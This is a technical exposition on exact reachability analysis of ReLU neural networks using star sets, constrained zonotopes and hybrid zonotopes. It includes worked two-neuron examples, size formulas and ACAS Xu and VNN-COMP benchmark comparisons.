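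In the two-neuron example, the first neuron computes ReLU(x + 1/2) and the second computes ReLU(x). The pattern labels below give the first neuron's state and then the second's, so "on-off" means that only the first is on.

With x = ξ₁, the pre-activations (z₁, z₂) = (ξ₁ + 1/2, ξ₁) form a line segment with centre (1/2, 0) and generator (1, 1). The half-space formula gives these equations for the cuts at the first neuron:

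- z₁ ≥ 0 adds -ξ₁ + 0.75ξ₂ = -0.25, which limits ξ₁ to [-1/2, 1].
- z₁ ≤ 0 adds ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₂ = -0.75, which limits ξ₁ to [-1, -1/2].

On the first of these pieces, z₂ runs from -1/2 to 1, so the second neuron is still unstable. Cutting with z₂ ≥ 0 adds the constraint -ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₃ = -0.5 and leaves ξ₁ in [0, 1]. Cutting with z₂ ≤ 0 adds ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₃ = -0.5 and leaves ξ₁ in [-1/2, 0]. On the other piece, z₂ never exceeds -1/2, so the second neuron is off throughout and the piece needs no cut, which leaves three pieces in total.

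| Pattern | Inputs | Hidden outputs (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off-off | -1 ≤ x ≤ -1/2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| on-off | -1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | (x + 1/2, 0) | x + 1/2 |
| on-on | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | (x + 1/2, x) | 1/2 |

Their union gives the exact output range [0, 1/2]. This proves safety for the threshold of 0.75, which the triangle relaxation left undecided. For the threshold of 0.4, the pieces show that the unsafe inputs are exactly those from -0.1 to 1.

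The fourth pattern, off-on, cannot occur, but it can still appear in the list as an empty set. Zhang and Xu's pseudocode computes the ranges once per layer, before any cut, when z₂ still runs from -1 to 1, so it also cuts the piece where the first neuron is off. The new equation, -ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₃ = -0.5, requires ξ₁ ≥ 0, which contradicts the earlier equation's requirement that ξ₁ ≤ -1/2. The emptiness LP returns 5/3 for this piece, which is above 1, so a verifier can delete it.

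### Star sets

Zhang and Xu adapted their algorithm from Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, who describe each piece as a star set,

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

The columns of V correspond to generators and the entries of α to factors, but α is not automatically bounded between -1 and 1, so any bounds must be included in the inequalities. Intersecting a star with a half-space h·z ≤ f adds the inequality (h·V)α ≤ f - h·c and no new variable. The on-off piece above, which needs three factors and two equations as a constrained zonotope, can be written as a star with one variable α = x, where -1/2 ≤ α ≤ 0.

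The difference grows with the number of cuts. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so a star keeps 5 variables throughout, while a constrained zonotope could reach 305 factors. The advantage of constrained zonotopes is that their factors always lie in a cube, so the closed formula gives quick but loose bounds. For bounded sets, the two forms describe the same polytopes, and splitting produces the same pieces.

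Tran and colleagues compared exact splitting with single-set enclosures on 17 ACAS Xu verification problems, all of them safe.

| Method | Problems proved safe | Time per problem | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotope | 5 of 17 | 0.05–0.10 s | 1 |
| One star, with the triangle relaxation | 14 of 17 | 5.5–13.8 s | 1 |
| Exact list of stars | 17 of 17 | 6.3–1,481 s | 90 |

The exact method runs faster on more cores because it can process the pieces independently. On one problem it took 790 seconds with one core, 80 seconds with ten and 31 seconds with 90. Reluplex, an exact verifier based on a constraint solver, took 653 seconds on the same problem without parallel computing. Much of the average 19-fold speed-up over Reluplex that Tran and colleagues report therefore comes from the extra hardware.

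Zhang and Xu tested their constrained-zonotope version on a three-layer ReLU network that controls a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets. They do not give the layer widths. They computed the reachable states over five time steps and measured each method's error by comparing the size of its final set with the size of the exact set.

| Method | Time | Error |
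|---|---|---|
| Exact list of constrained zonotopes | 1.214 s | 0 |
| One constrained zonotope, with the triangle relaxation | 0.320 s | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP, which bounds the network with linear functions | 0.031 s | 330 |
| Reach-LP with the input set divided into parts | 0.891 s | 19 |

On this small problem, the exact analysis takes about four times as long as the triangle relaxation and removes an error that is already small. Zhang and Xu also tested a Duffing oscillator, whose dynamics are nonlinear, so the final set is an enclosure even when the analysis of the network is exact. They give no running times for this test.

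### How long the list becomes

In the worst case, every unstable neuron doubles the list, so N unstable neurons produce 2^N pieces. This happens even in a simple network where each neuron computes ReLU(xᵢ) on its own input xᵢ from [-1, 1]. Every combination of signs occurs, so no piece is empty and emptiness checks cannot shorten the list.

Checks help when many neurons depend on few inputs. With one input, N first-layer neurons have at most N thresholds, which divide the line into at most N + 1 intervals. Without checks, the list could still grow to 2^N pieces, nearly all of them empty. With n inputs, the hyperplanes of N first-layer neurons divide the space into at most

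C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with N = 50 and n = 5, this is about 2.4 million, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15. A small input set crosses fewer of the hyperplanes and so produces fewer pieces, and later layers can then split each piece again.

The actual counts vary widely. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for one ACAS Xu network and input set. For a property that this network violates, 60 of those stars reached the unsafe region, and the complete set of unsafe inputs was computed from them in about one second. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) reports 338,600 patterns for another network and property, which is also far below 2^300.

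Image classifiers are harder to analyze exactly. Tran and colleagues sought the largest perturbation of one MNIST image for which they could prove robustness. On a network with 784 inputs and 140 neurons, a single star proved robustness up to 0.0048, and the exact method up to 0.0058 before running out of memory. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method exceeded the one-hour limit. The smallest of these networks has fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network, so the number of neurons alone does not predict the length of the list.

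Bak and colleagues test the sign of each unstable neuron on the current piece, which can take two LPs per neuron and piece. To reduce this number, they carry one concrete point of each piece through the network. The point's pre-activation at a neuron shows that one sign occurs, so usually only the other sign needs an LP. They also carry a plain zonotope that contains the piece. If the closed formula shows that the pre-activation has only one sign on this zonotope, the neuron needs no LP. The zonotope does not include the cuts themselves, but after each cut they shrink the ranges of its factors to fit the new half-space.

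These changes were tested on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Processing the pieces in nearly layer-by-layer order solved about 90. Following one piece to the output before starting the next solved about 120, mainly because it finds unsafe outputs sooner. Adding the concrete point and the zonotope raised this to about 145, and the full version with 12 threads solved all 180. On the problem with 338,600 patterns, the full version took 88 seconds, while the original star-set tool took 12,576 seconds to explore the same patterns. The improvements reduce the computation needed for each piece but not the number of pieces.

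### Using the unsafe set to shrink the input set

Much of an exact list may describe outputs far from the unsafe set. Koller and colleagues avoid computing these parts exactly. They propagate a plain zonotope through the network and use the unsafe set to work out which inputs could still be unsafe. They discard the rest and repeat the analysis on the smaller input set.

The method relies on the factors that the input and output zonotopes share. In the two-neuron example, the plain zonotope gave

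y = 0.3125 + 0.25ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ - 0.25ξ₃,

where ξ₁ comes from the input and the other two factors come from the ReLU relaxations. Suppose outputs of at least 0.75 are unsafe. The relaxation factors can add at most 0.1875 + 0.25 = 0.4375, so an unsafe output requires

0.25ξ₁ ≥ 0.75 - 0.3125 - 0.4375 = 0.

Every unsafe input must therefore have x ≥ 0. On the remaining inputs, [0, 1], both neurons are stable and the output is exactly 1/2, so the plain zonotope now proves the network safe without splitting any neuron. For a threshold of 0.6, the first round shrinks the input set to [-0.6, 1] and the second to [0.12, 1], where the output is again 1/2.

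In general, each inequality of the unsafe set produces one inequality on the input factors, so the remaining inputs form a constrained zonotope. To avoid solving LPs for its exact bounds, Koller and colleagues bound one factor at a time by giving all the others their most favourable values. The method then needs only matrix operations, which run well on GPUs. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, replacing the LPs in this way reduced the average time from 823 seconds to 1 second and barely changed the number of subproblems.

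If refinement is inconclusive, the verifier splits the input set, either at the midpoint of one input's range or where an unstable neuron's pre-activation is zero, and refines each part. This is a form of branch and bound. A part may still contain many activation patterns, because the verifier stops splitting it once the zonotope is enough to prove that the part is safe.

Refinement reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6% on acasxu, the ACAS Xu benchmark of the 2024 verification competition, and by 65.3% on safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. On safenlp it also raised the share of solved problems from 80.8% to 89.2%. However, the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds on acasxu and from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds on tllverifybench. The acasxu networks have only five inputs and the tllverifybench networks only two, and refinement removed few subproblems on tllverifybench.

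The competition also allows a comparison with nnenum, which Bak and colleagues built. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum still relies on star sets but combines them with coarser enclosures. The table lists the number of problems proved safe, then the number of counterexamples found. The table includes α-β-CROWN, which solved the largest share of problems, or tied for the largest, on all eight benchmarks that Koller and colleagues used.

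| Benchmark | nnenum | Koller and colleagues | α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 139 / 46 | 138 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| safenlp | 321 / 642 | 311 / 652 | 421 / 659 |
| tllverifybench | 2 / 16 | 15 / 17 | 15 / 17 |
| metaroom (images) | 44 / 2 | 90 / 7 | 91 / 7 |
| cora (images) | 20 / 6 | 18 / 128 | 24 / 134 |

Koller and colleagues ran their own tool on a laptop and took the other results from the competition, which used more powerful servers. On acasxu the three tools are almost equal. On metaroom, nnenum proves fewer than half as many problems safe as the other two, as expected if high-dimensional inputs produce long lists. But it also falls far behind on tllverifybench, where the networks have only two inputs. On cora it proves slightly more problems safe than the tool of Koller and colleagues, and its total is low because it finds only 6 counterexamples.

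## Hybrid zonotopes: encoding a whole ReLU network with binary variables

Splitting creates a new set for every activation pattern, and each new set repeats most of the matrices of the set it came from. A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces together, in one collection of matrices, and uses variables that can only be -1 or 1 to switch between them. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues introduced it in *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) for control systems that combine continuous dynamics with logical rules. It is the set

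Z = { c + Gξ + Hβ : Aξ + Bβ = b, every entry of ξ lies between -1 and 1, every entry of β is -1 or 1 }.

The entries of ξ are the continuous factors, and the columns of G are the continuous generators. The entries of β are the binary factors, and the columns of H are the binary generators. In the literature, ξ and β are usually written ξᶜ and ξᵇ. The size of the representation is given by the number of continuous generators n_g, binary generators n_b and equations n_c. If n_b = 0, the set is a constrained zonotope.

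Each choice of the binary factors β gives a constrained zonotope with centre c + Hβ and equations Aξ = b - Bβ. These pieces share the generators G and the constraint matrix A, and differ only in their centre and the right-hand side of their equations. There are 2^n_b ways to choose β, so a hybrid zonotope is a union of up to 2^n_b constrained zonotopes. There can be fewer because the equations may have no solution for some choices of β. A choice of β is feasible if its piece is not empty.

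Pieces that share G and A can still have different shapes. Take the one-dimensional set x = ξ₁ + 2β with the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ - β = 1. For β = -1, the equation becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0, so ξ₁ can take any value in [-1, 1] and x covers the interval [-3, -1]. For β = 1, it becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 2, which forces both factors to be 1 and leaves the single point x = 3. If the right-hand side were 2 instead of 1, β = 1 would require ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 3, which is impossible, so only the piece for β = -1 would remain.

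### Operations and how they change the size

The formulas for constrained zonotopes carry over, with the binary terms added. Let W be a second hybrid zonotope, with primes on all its symbols. An affine map gives

RZ + t = { Rc + t + RGξ + RHβ : Aξ + Bβ = b }.

The Cartesian product contains every pair of a point from Z and a point from W. It stacks the two centres and keeps both systems of equations:

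Z × W = { (c + Gξ + Hβ, c′ + G′ξ′ + H′β′) : Aξ + Bβ = b, A′ξ′ + B′β′ = b′ }.

The generalized intersection, the set of points z in Z with Rz in W, again needs one more equation for each row of R:

Z ∩_R W = { c + Gξ + Hβ : Aξ + Bβ = b, A′ξ′ + B′β′ = b′, RGξ + RHβ - G′ξ′ - H′β′ = c′ - Rc }.

Hybrid zonotopes are also closed under unions. Bird and Jain published the formula for the union separately. It keeps the factors of both sets and adds one binary factor to choose between the sets. For every existing factor, it also adds two slack factors, which hold the factors of the unchosen set at fixed values. The table gives the size after each operation, where m is the number of rows of R.

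| Operation | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | n_g | n_b | n_c |
| Cartesian product | n_g + n_g′ | n_b + n_b′ | n_c + n_c′ |
| Generalized intersection | n_g + n_g′ | n_b + n_b′ | n_c + n_c′ + m |
| Cut with a half-space | n_g + 1 | n_b | n_c + 1 |
| Union | 3(n_g + n_g′) + 2(n_b + n_b′) | n_b + n_b′ + 1 | n_c + n_c′ + 2(n_g + n_g′ + n_b + n_b′) |

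Taking a Cartesian product of hybrid zonotopes adds their sizes but multiplies their numbers of pieces. The product of ten sets with two pieces each has 1,024 pieces, but it needs only the ten binary factors that the sets already had. *zonoLAB* (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023) describes a MATLAB toolbox for these sets and includes a table of the computational complexity of each operation. The complexity of an affine map or a generalized intersection grows with the dimensions of R and the number of generators, and no operation in the table has a complexity that depends on the number of pieces. Tasks that handle the pieces separately do need more computation when there are more pieces. For example, to plot a hybrid zonotope, the toolbox has to find every feasible combination of binary values and plot each piece in turn.

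### The graph of one ReLU

A set can describe a function through its graph. For a single neuron, the graph is the set of pairs (z, h) with h = ReLU(z), where z is the pre-activation. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, build this graph on an interval [-a, a] from three copies of one parallelogram. All three have the generators (a/2, a/2) and (a/2, 0), and only their centres differ:

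| Parallelogram | Centre | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (0, a/2) | (-a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a), (0, a) |
| P₂ | (-a, -a/2) | (-2a, -a), (-a, -a), (0, 0), (-a, 0) |
| P₃ | (a, a/2) | (0, 0), (a, 0), (2a, a), (a, a) |

The two lower edges of P₁, from (-a, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (a, a), are the graph of the ReLU. P₂ lies below the flat edge, P₃ lies to the right of the sloped edge, and each meets P₁ only along the edge it borders. The graph is therefore the intersection of P₁ with the union of P₂ and P₃.

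That union needs no special formula because the two parallelograms have the same generators. A hybrid zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the binary generator (a, a/2) is P₃ when β = 1 and P₂ when β = -1. Its size is (2, 1, 0), and the size of P₁ is (2, 0, 0). Intersecting the two sets adds one equation for each of the plane's two coordinates, so the graph has size (4, 1, 2).

Writing out the equations shows what the binary factor does. With factors ξ₁ and ξ₂ for P₁, the graph has the coordinates

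z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂) and h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁).

With factors ξ₃ and ξ₄ for the other two parallelograms, setting the coordinates equal and dividing by a/2 gives

ξ₁ + ξ₂ - ξ₃ - ξ₄ - 2β = 0 and ξ₁ - ξ₃ - β = -1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equivalent pair that is easier to read:

ξ₁ - ξ₃ = β - 1 and ξ₂ - ξ₄ = β + 1.

If β = 1, the right-hand equation becomes ξ₂ - ξ₄ = 2. Both factors lie between -1 and 1, so ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₄ = -1. The left-hand equation sets ξ₃ equal to ξ₁, which stays free. The coordinates are z = h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁), so the neuron is on and its pre-activation runs from 0 to a. If β = -1, the roles are reversed. The left-hand equation forces ξ₁ = -1, so h = 0, and z = (a/2)(ξ₂ - 1) runs from -a to 0. The binary factor β is therefore the state of the neuron, with 1 for on and -1 for off.

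### From one neuron to the whole network

Suppose a layer has k neurons, inputs x and pre-activations z = Wx + t, and a hybrid zonotope X already describes the inputs. Adding the layer takes three steps.

1. The Cartesian product of k single-neuron graphs describes all the neurons of the layer, not yet connected to anything. Its size is (4k, k, 2k).
2. The product lists its coordinates neuron by neuron, as (z₁, h₁, z₂, h₂, ...). A permutation matrix reorders them into all the pre-activations followed by all the outputs. This is a linear map, so the size does not change.
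3. The product with X contains all triples (x, z, h), including those in which z has nothing to do with x. A generalized intersection keeps only the triples with Wx - z = -t. The set on the other side of this intersection is the single point -t, which has no factors, so the step adds k equations and nothing else.

The outputs h are the inputs of the next layer, and the steps repeat. After the last hidden layer, an affine map computes the network's output y from h and discards the intermediate coordinates, leaving the pairs (x, y). Each neuron adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations (two for its own graph and one for its link to the previous layer). No step introduces error, so the result is the exact graph of the network.

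Ortiz and colleagues state this as a theorem. A ReLU network with N neurons is exactly a hybrid zonotope with 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations. Their own examples have more continuous generators than that:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons N | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of a function of two variables | 2 | 40 | 162 | 40 | 120 |
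| Controller | 2 | 12 | 50 | 12 | 36 |
| Classifier of handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 824 | 10 | 30 |

In every row the count is n + 4N, where n is the number of inputs. The theorem omits the n generators for the input box, which needs one factor per input. The classifier needs these generators because its inputs fill a 784-dimensional box, and a finite union of sets with 40 continuous factors each is at most 40-dimensional. The correct size for this construction is therefore (n + 4N, N, 3N). An ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, would have size (1205, 300, 900).

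The same omission appears in a corollary about input sets. One way to analyse a new input set X is to build the graph once over a large box and then intersect it with X. This adds the size of X and n linking equations, and the n generators of the box remain. The corollary counts the equations but not these generators. The other way is to start the assembly from X itself, which avoids the extra equations and generators but requires repeating the construction for every new X. Ortiz and colleagues prefer the reusable graph because a robustness study may examine many input sets for the same network.

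The range [-a, a] must contain every pre-activation that the inputs can produce. If a pre-activation falls outside it for some input, the equations have no solution there, so the graph omits that input and a verifier could declare an unsafe network safe. The theorem's proof uses the same a for the inputs and for all the neurons, which does not work for every network. In the two-neuron example, the input x = a gives the first neuron a pre-activation of a + 1/2, which is out of range however large a is. Fixing the input set first and then choosing the neurons' range avoids this problem. For x in [-1, 1], a = 3/2 is enough.

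### Using pre-activation bounds

A common range for all neurons is simple but wasteful, because it treats every neuron as unstable. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, give each neuron its own bounds l and u and distinguish three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the graph is the line segment from (l, l) to (u, u).
- If u ≤ 0, the graph is the line segment from (l, 0) to (u, 0).
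- If l < 0 < u, the graph is the union of the segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (u, u).

The graph of a stable neuron is a line segment, which is a zonotope with one generator, so it needs no binary factor. The graph of an unstable neuron has two segments, which must both end where the pre-activation is zero. Read literally, the paper's formula reuses the full-length segments from the stable cases, which would allow a neuron with a positive pre-activation to output 0.

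The parallelogram construction also adapts to separate bounds. Stretching the first generator to (u/2, u/2) and the second to (-l/2, 0) gives

z = (l + u)/2 + (u/2)ξ₁ - (l/2)ξ₂ and h = (u/2)(1 + ξ₁),

with the same two equations as before, ξ₁ - ξ₃ = β - 1 and ξ₂ - ξ₄ = β + 1. With β = 1 the neuron is on and z runs from 0 to u, and with β = -1 it is off and z runs from l to 0. The size is still (4, 1, 2), and setting l = -a and u = a recovers the original version.

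Suppose p neurons are unstable and s are stable. With one generator and one linking equation for each stable neuron, the whole graph has size (n + 4p + s, p, 3p + s). The output of a stable neuron is an affine expression in the earlier factors, so using that expression directly reduces the size to (n + 4p, p, 3p).

In the triangle relaxation, loose bounds enlarge the triangle and with it the enclosure of the output. In the exact encoding, they only extend the neuron's graph to pre-activations that never occur, and the linking equations remove these, so the represented set stays the same as long as the bounds are valid. Loose bounds can still make the encoding larger, because a stable neuron gets an unnecessary binary factor if the bounds don't prove it stable.

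This gives a reason to prefer fast bounds to exact ones. In earlier work, Zhang and Xu computed the exact range of every neuron by solving MILPs for each layer. The 2025 paper replaces the MILPs with CROWN, a relaxation-based method that runs on GPUs. The paper also offers two approximations for large networks, and the result is exact when both are off.

### The two-neuron example

The network y = ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x) on [-1, 1] has one input and two unstable neurons, with bounds [-1/2, 3/2] and [-1, 1]. Its graph therefore has size (9, 2, 6). Let x = ξ₁, let ξ₂ to ξ₅ and β₁ belong to the first neuron, and let ξ₆ to ξ₉ and β₂ belong to the second. The formulas for separate bounds give

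z₁ = 0.5 + 0.75ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃ and h₁ = 0.75 + 0.75ξ₂,

z₂ = 0.5ξ₆ + 0.5ξ₇ and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ξ₆.

The graph is the set of points

(x, y) = (ξ₁, 0.25 + 0.75ξ₂ - 0.5ξ₆)

whose factors satisfy six equations:

- ξ₂ - ξ₄ = β₁ - 1 and ξ₃ - ξ₅ = β₁ + 1, which set the state of the first neuron.
- ξ₆ - ξ₈ = β₂ - 1 and ξ₇ - ξ₉ = β₂ + 1, which set the state of the second.
- 0.75ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃ = ξ₁, which links the first neuron to the input through z₁ = x + 1/2.
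- 0.5ξ₆ + 0.5ξ₇ = ξ₁, which links the second through z₂ = x.

The binary factors do not appear in the formula for (x, y). Their generators are zero, and they act only through the equations. Going through the four combinations recovers the pieces that splitting produced:

| β₁, β₂ | Factors that the equations fix | Limits on x from each neuron | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1, -1 | ξ₂ = -1, ξ₆ = -1 | [-1, -1/2] and [-1, 0] | y = 0 for x in [-1, -1/2] |
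| 1, -1 | ξ₃ = 1, ξ₆ = -1 | [-1/2, 1] and [-1, 0] | y = x + 1/2 for x in [-1/2, 0] |
| 1, 1 | ξ₃ = 1, ξ₇ = 1 | [-1/2, 1] and [0, 1] | y = 1/2 for x in [0, 1] |
| -1, 1 | ξ₂ = -1, ξ₇ = 1 | [-1, -1/2] and [0, 1] | empty |

In the second row, for instance, ξ₃ = 1 turns the first link into 0.75ξ₂ = x - 0.25. Substituting this and ξ₆ = -1 into the formula for y gives 0.25 + x - 0.25 + 0.5 = x + 1/2. In the last row, the first neuron is off and the second is on. The construction does not explicitly exclude this pattern, but the two links hold only for ranges of x that do not overlap.

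The exact representation uses nine continuous generators, two binary generators and six equations, slightly more than the triangle relaxation of the same network, which had seven generators and four equations. A smaller input set reduces these numbers. For x in [-1/4, 1], the first neuron is always on, and the exact representation needs only five continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations if this stable neuron gets no factors of its own. For x in [0, 1], both neurons are stable, and a single generator is enough.

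### Feasible combinations and activation patterns

Each choice of the binary factors assigns a state to every neuron, and the choice is feasible if some input produces those states. The feasible choices therefore correspond to the activation patterns that occur, except that a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero satisfies the equations with either value of β. For example, with the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), all four combinations are feasible at x = 0, although the two neurons are never on together. Such extra pieces arise only when neurons switch at the same input, and they contain only points that also belong to other pieces.

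Ortiz and colleagues counted the feasible combinations of binary factors for a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons. They trained it on 400 grid points to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂) for inputs between -5 and 5. Of the 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, only 829 are feasible. Each gives one flat facet of the network's output surface over the input square, and together the facets approximate the target function. The 12-neuron controller from the same paper has 32 feasible combinations out of 4,096.

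Vincent and Schwager's estimate of N^n gives 1,600 for the 40-neuron network and 144 for the controller. The true numbers are about half of the first estimate and a quarter of the second. Both networks have only two inputs, so neither count is much evidence about image classifiers. Ortiz and colleagues don't report how long it took to find the 829 combinations.

The feasible combinations can be found without testing all 2^40. *Hybrid zonotopes* describes how to store them in a binary tree, in which each level fixes one more binary factor. If the equations have no solution after the first few factors are fixed, even when the remaining binary factors can take any value in [-1, 1], the whole branch below can be dropped.

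The hybrid zonotope's 162 continuous generators, 40 binary generators and 120 equations describe all 829 facets without listing each one.

### Why a union at every neuron grows exponentially

The linear size comes from the order of the operations, which differs in an earlier construction. Zhang and Xu (2022) developed that construction in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, at the same time as Ortiz and colleagues but independently. Their method cuts the current set in two at each unstable neuron, as exact splitting does, but then takes the union of the two parts, so the algorithm always handles a single hybrid zonotope.

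The result is exact, but the union formula treats the two parts as unrelated sets, so it keeps two copies of every factor from the set before the cut. With n_b binary factors before the neuron, there are 2n_b + 1 after it. Starting from none, the count reaches 2^N - 1 after N unstable neurons. Zhang and Xu put the worst-case number of continuous generators on the order of 4^N - 1. The union formula printed in their paper multiplies the number of continuous generators by about six per neuron. A leaner variant, used in one of their examples, adds one slack factor per existing factor instead of two, which gives the multiplier of four.

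The graph construction also takes the union of two sets, P₂ and P₃, at every neuron. But it forms this union in the plane of a single neuron, before connecting the neuron to anything else, so there are no earlier factors to copy. The later steps are products and intersections, for which the sizes of the combined sets add.

For the two-neuron example, applying the printed union formula twice gives 82 continuous generators, 3 binary generators and 78 equations, compared with 9, 2 and 6 for the graph. The difference soon becomes prohibitive:

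| Unstable neurons | Binary factors, graph construction | Binary factors, union at every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 4,095 |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

The right-hand column depends only on how many neurons are unstable, not on how many activation patterns occur, so the union construction can be worse than a plain list. Merging M non-empty sets into one hybrid zonotope takes M - 1 unions and therefore M - 1 binary factors. The 829 pieces of the function-approximation network would need 828 binary factors, which is many more than 40 but far fewer than a trillion.

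The growth hardly matters on very small networks. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and Xu report that the union construction ran about twice as fast as their list of constrained zonotopes on two small controllers. They have since moved to the graph construction, whose size they describe in their 2025 paper as proportional to the total number of neurons.

Verification can still be hard with a representation of linear size. Checking each set in an exact list requires only an LP, but even checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires solving an MILP, which in the worst case means searching through exponentially many combinations of the binary factors. The advantage is that the solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once and only has to consider those that are relevant to the question.

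Exact MILP encodings of ReLU networks existed before hybrid zonotopes and had the same advantage. According to Ortiz and colleagues, the difference is that solving an MILP answers one question about a network, while a hybrid zonotope is a set that can be used in further maps and intersections, because its factors still connect the outputs to the inputs.

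## What binary variables make representable

A constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope. A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors, which let it represent any finite union of bounded convex polytopes and nothing else. The polytopes may overlap, touch or lie apart, and may have different dimensions, so the set can be non-convex, have a hole or consist of several separate parts. The graph of a ReLU network is one such union, as are non-convex input sets, logical conditions and the graphs of several other activation functions.

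### Why the class is exactly the finite unions

*Hybrid zonotopes* proves that a set is a hybrid zonotope if and only if it is a finite union of constrained zonotopes. That every hybrid zonotope is such a union follows directly from the definition, because the binary factors can take only finitely many values and each choice gives a constrained zonotope.

The other direction needs a formula for the union of two sets. Let Z have centre c, generators G and equations Aξ = b, let W have the same symbols with primes, and let γ be a new binary factor. The union consists of the points

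p = (c + c′)/2 + γ(c - c′)/2 + Gξ + G′ξ′

whose factors satisfy

Aξ = b(1 + γ)/2 and A′ξ′ = b′(1 - γ)/2,

|ξᵢ| ≤ (1 + γ)/2 and |ξ′ⱼ| ≤ (1 - γ)/2.

If γ = 1, the last condition forces ξ′ = 0, leaving p = c + Gξ with Aξ = b, which defines Z. The same argument gives W when γ = -1.

The definition of a hybrid zonotope does not allow limits that depend on γ, so two slack factors s and s′ per factor enforce them through equations:

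ξᵢ + s = (1 - γ)/2 and s′ - ξᵢ = (1 - γ)/2.

With γ = 1, these equations only set s = -ξᵢ and s′ = ξᵢ. With γ = -1, they become s = 1 - ξᵢ and s′ = 1 + ξᵢ, and since neither slack factor can exceed 1, ξᵢ must be 0. Any binary factors already in Z cannot be 0, so the full identity fixes them at -1 and adjusts the constants to match. Adding polytopes one at a time in this way combines any finite list into a single hybrid zonotope.

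A hybrid zonotope is a finite union of bounded polytopes and contains its whole boundary. It therefore cannot represent a disc, which has a curved edge; a half-space, which is unbounded; or a half-open interval, which lacks one of its end points. The graph of tanh is curved, so a hybrid zonotope cannot represent it exactly. Sign activations also cause a difficulty because their graphs lack end points at the jump.

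### How many binary factors a set needs

A hybrid zonotope with n_b binary factors is a union of at most 2^n_b convex pieces, so a set that needs at least N pieces needs at least log₂ N binary factors.

For the graph of a network, N is at least the number of different affine functions that the network computes on its regions. A convex piece of the graph contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so the network must be affine on that piece. The two-neuron example computes the three affine functions 0, x + 1/2 and 1/2. Since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, its graph needs at least two binary factors, and the encoding with one factor per neuron uses two.

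The encodings of larger networks can be further from the minimum number of binary factors. If the 829 facets of the 40-neuron network are all different, its graph needs at least 10 binary factors, while the encoding uses 40. The 12-neuron controller has 32 feasible combinations, so 5 binary factors might be enough. *Hybrid zonotopes* measures efficiency by dividing n_b by the base-2 logarithm of the number of feasible combinations, and the ideal ratio is 1. The ratio is 4.1 for the 40-neuron network and 2.4 for the 12-neuron controller.

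The lower bound is attainable for any list of N polytopes. Each polytope gets a different code of k = ⌈log₂ N⌉ zeros and ones, and a continuous weight δᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to 1, and the weighted average of the codes must consist of zeros and ones only. The codes are corners of a cube, and an average of different corners is never a corner, so all the weight must fall on one polytope.

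This saving requires a list of the network's affine pieces, and finding those pieces takes most of the computation. The encoding with one binary factor per neuron doesn't need the list. It is also optimal in the worst case, because a network that applies ReLU(xᵢ) to each of N separate inputs has 2^N affine pieces and needs N binary factors.

### Non-convex inputs, complements and logic

Suppose that the input to the two-neuron example lies in [-1, -1/2] or in [1/2, 1]. One continuous and one binary factor describe this set:

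x = 0.25ξ + 0.75β.

The network outputs 0 on the left interval and 1/2 on the right, so the reachable set consists of two points. If outputs between 0.2 and 0.3 are unsafe, the network is safe. A verifier restricted to convex input sets would have to analyse the two intervals separately or cover them with [-1, 1]. The larger interval contains x = -0.25, where the output is 0.25, so the verifier would find an unsafe output that no permitted input produces.

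Unsafe sets are also often non-convex. In a robustness check with ten classes, an output is unsafe if any of the other nine classes scores at least as high as the correct one. The unsafe set is therefore a union of nine half-spaces, which become polytopes when intersected with a bounded region that contains all the outputs. Four binary factors are enough to represent the union of these polytopes as a single hybrid zonotope.

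Many requirements describe the safe outputs instead, so the unsafe set is their complement, which is harder to construct than a union. One suitable choice of factors is enough to prove that a point x lies in a constrained zonotope, but proving that x lies outside requires ruling out every choice. *Hybrid zonotopes* solves this by computing how much the cube of factors would have to grow to reach x. Let δ be the smallest number for which some ξ with Aξ = b and every |ξᵢ| ≤ 1 + δ gives the point x. For a full-dimensional set, δ is negative inside, zero on the boundary and positive outside.

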